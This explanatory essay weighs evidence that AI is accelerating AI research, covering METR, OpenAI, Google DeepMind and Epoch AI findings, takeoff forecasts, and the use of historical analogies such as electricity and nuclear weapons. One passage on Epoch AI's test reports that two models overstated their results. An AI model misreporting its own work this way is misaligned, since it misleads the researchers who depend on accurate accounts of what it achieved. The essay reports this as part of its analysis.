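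METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80 per cent. Growth in the computing power for training didn't explain the speed-up, and other causes, such as new data or a burst of hiring, didn't seem able to sustain it for so long. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more for the cause than for the speed.

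Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a competing explanation. It cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its models on many more chips. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress was catching up with its rivals, which would make its pace a poor guide to the field.

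The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as they would be without it. Yet the models improved only twice as fast. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, but we would also expect such a gap if experiments or human decisions were delaying the rest of the work.

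Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's 2025 paper, tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's code output, which by the second quarter of 2026 had risen to eight times its 2021–2024 level. Coding is only part of research, so researchers' total output need not have grown as much. Kwa (2026) calculated that it must still have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition is a big assumption, because AI can easily write a lot of unnecessary code.

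OpenAI has published more detail about individual tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how often its agents finished real research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Some of this increase may be due to a change in what researchers asked them to do. These results are also averages, and success rates differed widely between kinds of work. They were 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

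These horizons are much shorter than METR's. A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The difference is greater at 80 per cent success, where Naam calculates that the agents could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the gap from the benchmark trend has been growing. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, because an expert who already knows the code may need a tenth of the time that a skilled newcomer does. The rest is probably because real work is messy, with unclear instructions and no automatic check on the answer.

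People at OpenAI also still came up with most of the important ideas. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already perform 46% of short research tasks on their own"), staff in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed theirs with an agent. The company's index of progress had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17 per cent faster, a much smaller increase than Anthropic's near doubling. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also cautions that more activity isn't the same as faster progress.

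In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in between, but the October account was based on measurements, so it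 deserves more weight until the company publishes newer ones.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested the ability that matters most for Good's argument by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method. One task can't show how often AI would succeed across the field, but the result fits the companies' reports that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try.

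None of this yet tests whether r is greater than 1. As AI takes over work from people, each additional share it takes over adds research effort, so progress can speed up for a time even if software has sharply diminishing returns. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

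### Forecasts for 2027 and after

The AI Futures Project, which published a scenario of rapid takeoff called "AI 2027" in 2025, shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of its forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast depends heavily on the question on which METR and the economists disagree.

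The original scenario has a mixed record. Naam points out that in its fast version, AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, far longer than 27 hours. But by thezvi's account, the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. If both are right, AI has become useful in research before it could work alone for long, which is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

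More cautious forecasters have also made mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, training that rewards correct answers. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

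Growth in world output has not been unusual so far. To complete the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, output would have to average about five times its current growth rate. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, evidence about r could arrive well before that doubling is complete. Once AI does nearly all the research at some company, it will have little human work left to take over, and further acceleration would have to come from better software or more chips.

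## When does a historical analogy count as evidence?

Measurements inside AI companies show how fast a few models are improving, but not yet how those models will affect wages, wars or economic growth. People who forecast such effects therefore usually turn to history, and say AI will be like electricity, nuclear weapons or the arrival of humans among the other apes. Each comparison is accurate in some respects, but that alone is no reason to believe the prediction that comes with it.

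### Likenesses and causes

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who said that a dead snail in it had made her ill. Carelessness at the factory could foreseeably hurt her, and she had no chance to examine the drink first. Nine years later a court applied the same principle to a firm whose bad repairs had made a lift collapse. But a workman hurt by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its faults. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but his case lacked the feature on which the first ruling depended.

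The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) argues that overall likeness is an unreliable guide, and that an extra likeness can make an argument weaker. The entry gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Today's Mars is therefore more like Antarctica, but life was more likely on ancient Mars because cold hinders it.

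The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for each case. Reading across shows which features the cases share, and reading down shows how the features of one case depend on each other. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. He listed shared features but gave no reason to think that any of them, such as having a moon, helps a planet to support life. Hesse (1966) required the features of the old case to be causally linked, and she rejected an analogy if the new case clearly lacked something essential to those links.

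Paul Bartha's later version has two similar conditions. In the old case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and the new case must have no critical difference that would prevent the same connection. Which differences are critical depends on the prediction. Bartha doesn't require the cause to be known, because some good analogies have worked without that knowledge. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and asked whether pointed metal would attract lightning too. He didn't know why points attracted electricity, but he could call for a test: "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run such an experiment on a whole economy, so someone forecasting AI needs to know the cause more than Franklin did.

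To test a historical analogy, a forecaster names the outcome she wants to predict, finds what caused it in the old case, checks whether the same cause is present in the new one, and looks for differences that would stop it from working. An analogy that passes this test may still show only that a prediction is worth taking seriously. Darwin thought the breeding of farm animals made natural selection probable in only a "very slight degree", and he went on to test how many other facts the theory explained.

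John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. As Bartha explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Norton thinks the strength of each inference depends on a fact about the particular cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, near the edge of the sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norton's view gives little guidance when nobody knows whether the two cases share such a fact. Most forecasts about AI are made without that knowledge.

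### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, the dynamo, which generates electricity, was widespread for nearly forty years afterwards without its effects showing up in the productivity statistics.

The usual explanation comes from the economist Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then place the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest, but this often required a new building. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories, and they took another twenty years to supply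 more than half.

In Hesse's columns, the analogy looks like this:

| | American factories after 1882 | Offices since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What worked early | Electric motors | AI that drafts, writes code and answers questions |
| What owners did first | Put a motor in place of the steam engine | Add an assistant to existing routines |
| What delayed the gains | Buildings and jobs arranged around a shaft | Rules and jobs arranged around people |
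| Outcome | Large gains after about forty years | Large gains only after firms reorganise (the prediction) |

The cause seems to be present in many offices. If an insurer's AI reads a claim in a minute instead of an hour, but the claim then waits nine days for a signature, the customer will hardly notice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to follow this pattern, report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the steps AI speeds up are rarely the ones that delay the work.

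The analogy is much weaker evidence for how long the delay will last. Factory owners were reluctant to abandon sound buildings, whereas a firm can start using AI without changing its buildings. AI might also help to redesign the work, which dynamos couldn't do. On the other hand, rules, habits and responsibility for mistakes could take decades to change. We can't tell from the electricity record how much of the forty years was due to buildings and how much to habits, so the analogy supports a forecast of delay but not one of forty years.

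### Nuclear weapons

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible, not because their physics is similar. This comparison would be circular as evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because it already assumes that AI could cause one. A useful nuclear analogy has to start from something that happened with the bomb and explain why it happened. For example, the bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but it got that energy from atomic nuclei, and software has no counterpart to that.

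The bomb also spread slowly. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that one cause is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or something like it, which is hard to make. Even so, governments needed an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force to limit its spread.

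The analogy therefore implies that governments could control AI by controlling some scarce ingredient, but it fails at the third step. The main techniques for building AI are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since training a leading model takes a great many of them and few factories can make them. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. Chip controls might therefore slow training but do little to stop a finished model from spreading.

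The bomb's origins make a better analogy. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about powerful new bombs and mentioned German interest in uranium. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes how the warning helped start the race to build the bomb, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Fear that a rival would build it first caused that race, and the same fear is easy to find among AI companies and governments. Companies would compete to sell AI even without this fear, so it can only add to a race that has other causes. The analogy supports a modest prediction that warnings about a technology may speed up its development, but it isn't evidence that the warnings about AI are correct.

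### The evolution of human intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument that a modest change to a brain took people to the Moon fails because nobody has established how much of that achievement the brain explains. People with brains about as large as ours lived in Africa some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so a large brain was not enough by itself. Language and culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, may explain much of the outcome.

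If better brains were the main cause of the human leap, a better design for AI might produce a similar one. If culture was the main cause, the prediction is less clear. Language models have already trained on much of what people have written, so they may already have most of the benefit of human culture. But thousands of AI copies that shared every discovery might accumulate knowledge faster than any human society has. Until we know the cause, the analogy makes a leap plausible but doesn't help much in estimating its probability.

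Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses evolution to argue that minds better than ours are possible. He was answering a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Evolution on the African savanna never selected people for winning forecasting contests, he says, so we have no reason to think that they are as good at it as anything could be.

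This is a good reason not to expect a ceiling exactly at the human level, but how far a better mind could surpass us depends on the task. It could beat us at chess, but not at guessing coin tosses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that forecasting is unlike chess, and that expert teams with fairly simple software can already get almost all the achievable accuracy. They also count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they and Alexander are partly comparing different things.

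Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no single scale across species, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could make good predictions about either without knowing this. The comparison is a fair answer to the point about scales, because a difference can be important even if we can't measure it exactly, but it isn't evidence that AI will ever be that far ahead of us.

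### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Even among electrical inventions, the lesson depends on which one we pick. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the compound microscope.

The light bulb made work easier and safer, but once every workplace had it there was little more to gain. If better lighting raises output per hour by 4 per cent over twenty years, productivity grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster during those years. Growth then returns to its old pace, though output per hour stays higher. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology, so it kept improving and led to further inventions, each of which gave growth another temporary boost. Because these boosts overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer. The microscope made research itself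 more productive, which can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding uses for it.

Baily and colleagues cite field studies in which AI made call-centre staff 14 per cent more productive and let programmers finish a task 56 per cent faster. Those results would fit the light bulb just as well as the dynamo or the microscope. To look for signs of the latter two, they examined how widely people use generative AI, whether it is still improving, and what other innovations it has prompted. They also searched patents, companies' calls with investors and the topics of users' queries for evidence of its use in research. They concluded that it has the characteristics of both, but did not claim that a productivity boom is certain. About 80 per cent of the firms in a McKinsey survey they cite had seen no tangible effect on profits. To produce a boom, AI also has to do more than replace the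 fading gains from older computing, which are already part of the growth trend.

Their evidence about AI's characteristics is stronger than their inference from those characteristics to growth. Their list of general-purpose technologies runs from domesticated plants to the internet, but people add technologies to such a list after seeing how large their effects were. The list therefore can't show how often a promising technology with the same characteristics turns out to matter. The microscope also shows that major effects can take centuries to arrive. Instrument makers were building compound microscopes around 1600, but the germ theory of disease came only in the late nineteenth century.

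The case for comparing AI to the microscope has become stronger since they wrote, because AI has now solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and METR thinks it has sped up research at one AI company. Whether this will raise productivity elsewhere depends on how quickly other people use the results.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in April 2025 and became the best-known case for expecting slow change. They compare AI with electricity in the second sentence, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. In a World Bank lecture of the same name, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster progress at the first stage doesn't remove the delays at the other three.

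The essay draws on a review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones are harder to test for safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The essay also cites a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which works out to about a quarter for each hour of use.

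The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding on a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. In one study the project cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap, but the two sides evidently disagree about current use of AI as well as future use.

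The wider American economy has so far looked fairly ordinary. In May, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he noted output was growing at an average pace, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Baily and colleagues acknowledge that productivity growth had picked up by mid-2025, but it was far below the rates that economists credit to computing in the late 1990s.

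This is roughly what the electricity analogy predicts for a technology's first few years. But it is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, because its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Wages and unemployment could look much the same at this stage whichever side is right.

The most serious difference between AI and electricity is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once, whereas having better motors did not lead a factory to invent better ones. *Lab vs. Life* describes a normal technology as one that improves through lessons from actual use, so it cannot progress until people have used it. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years of development and careful road trials, whereas the program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself. Running a hospital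 is more like driving, but programming and mathematics are more like chess, because a computer can check the results.

The AI Futures Project doubts that even driving has to be slow to learn, since teenagers learn it in a few months. It attributes the delay to current AI needing far more data than people do, a limitation that later systems might overcome. That is possible, but a system that learns quickly would still have to convince regulators it is safe.

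Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may improve itself but think the limits on its power lie mostly in the work of building, testing and adopting products. They wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, though such a speedup doesn't amount to self-improvement without people. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

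Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow change applies to jobs much better than to misuse. They report that Thompson agrees with them about the labour market but considers the risks abnormal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. They argue separately that society can invest in defences against misuse, and that controls on the models themselves would be costly and easy to get around. The analogy with electricity is no evidence for these claims, so someone could accept their forecast for wages and reject their view of cyberattacks.

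Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. That is right, because two things can spread at the same speed for different reasons. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that Narayanan expects AI to automate large parts of human occupations, which would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant to divide technologies into normal and abnormal, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They also call their thesis almost tautological. That may be true of the claim that effects depend on use, but the forecast that change will take decades is not tautological and is worth testing.

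### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters sometimes call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". One side cites electricity, the other cites human evolution, and neither has to concede. The choice of comparison matters even among similar products. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. They also point out that Threads, a social app from Meta, started equally fast and then disappointed.

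In a 2024 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that no reference class is clearly correct, but that the choice matters less in some fields than in others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers it uses. The choice is harder for political events, such as forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks such classes are still useful. For human extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Kapoor and Narayanan think these classes provide almost no information about the risk.

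The same writers could consistently put AI in a class with electricity a year later because they were asking a different question. Firms have often had to learn to use a new machine, but nobody has ever lost control of a machine more intelligent than people. A class can be good evidence about one outcome and useless for another, so the first step is to name the outcome.

Forecasters who disagree about which reference class to use can use several and weight them. Suppose one class gives a 10 per cent chance of a productivity boom within ten years and another gives 60 per cent. Two forecasters who each use only their favourite class are 50 points apart. If each gives 70 per cent of the weight to the favourite and 30 per cent to the other, their forecasts are 25 and 45 per cent, which are 20 points apart. The weights are still judgements, and a class with no causal connection to the outcome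 should get no weight. But the forecasters can now see how much of their disagreement comes from the weights, and argue about those.

Naming the causal feature before looking at the cases is better still, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can too easily pick one that gives the desired answer. A forecaster might say in advance that a technology raises productivity slowly if its users have to rebuild their workplaces around it. By that rule, the electric motor belongs with the slow cases and the LED bulb, which fits the old socket, belongs with the fast ones. The forecaster can then check whether other technologies follow the rule. AI would fall into both groups, since an assistant that proofreads letters fits into an existing workplace but a system that replaces a claims department does not.

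Makrehchi applies a similar idea to the future, with five tests of whether AI is still following the usual pattern. One is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or break down within months. Another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. The tests would be more useful with numbers, because "materially" is vague enough that both sides could claim that the results support them. Makrehchi also takes comfort from history, in which societies eventually brought every great disruption under control, from the Black Death to nuclear weapons. This record is poor evidence that civilisation will survive the next disruption, because nobody would have been left to record one that ended it.

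### Are disputes about AI really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that no amount of technical knowledge will settle these disputes, because they are fundamentally disagreements about history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They say the two camps differ on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress tends to speed up, hold steady or stall. They think none of these questions has a scientific answer.

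Fisher and Severini's thesis explains why experts with the same training can disagree so widely, and why new results often change so few minds. But it was more convincing when they wrote in January 2025 than it is now. Whether machines can have genuine intelligence remains a philosophical question, but a forecaster mostly needs to know what they can do, and the mathematical results of 2026 partly show this. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people won't do better than people. He was writing about tasks where nobody has good information about the right outcome. Mathematics isn't one of those tasks, so AI's proofs don't refute him, though they do rule out the broader claim that such systems can never surpass the people they learn from.

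Claims about time frames have also become easier to test. Readers can soon check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 against events, while a forecast for the 2040s depends heavily on a view of history.

Measurement has made the most difference to the third question. Fisher and Severini describe progress as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, with runaway growth if innovations increase faster and stagnation if bottlenecks do. For AI software, the outcome depends roughly on whether r, the number of doublings of software for each doubling of research effort, is above or below 1. Nobody knows yet, but researchers can estimate r from records of effort and results, and people who disagree about the whole of history could still agree on the method.

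Their thesis holds up better for the wider economy. Even a reliable value of r would not show how soon hospitals, courts and building sites will change. Forecasters can measure current adoption, but to predict the next twenty years they still have to decide which past technologies AI resembles. A few years of ordinary growth are compatible with several answers.
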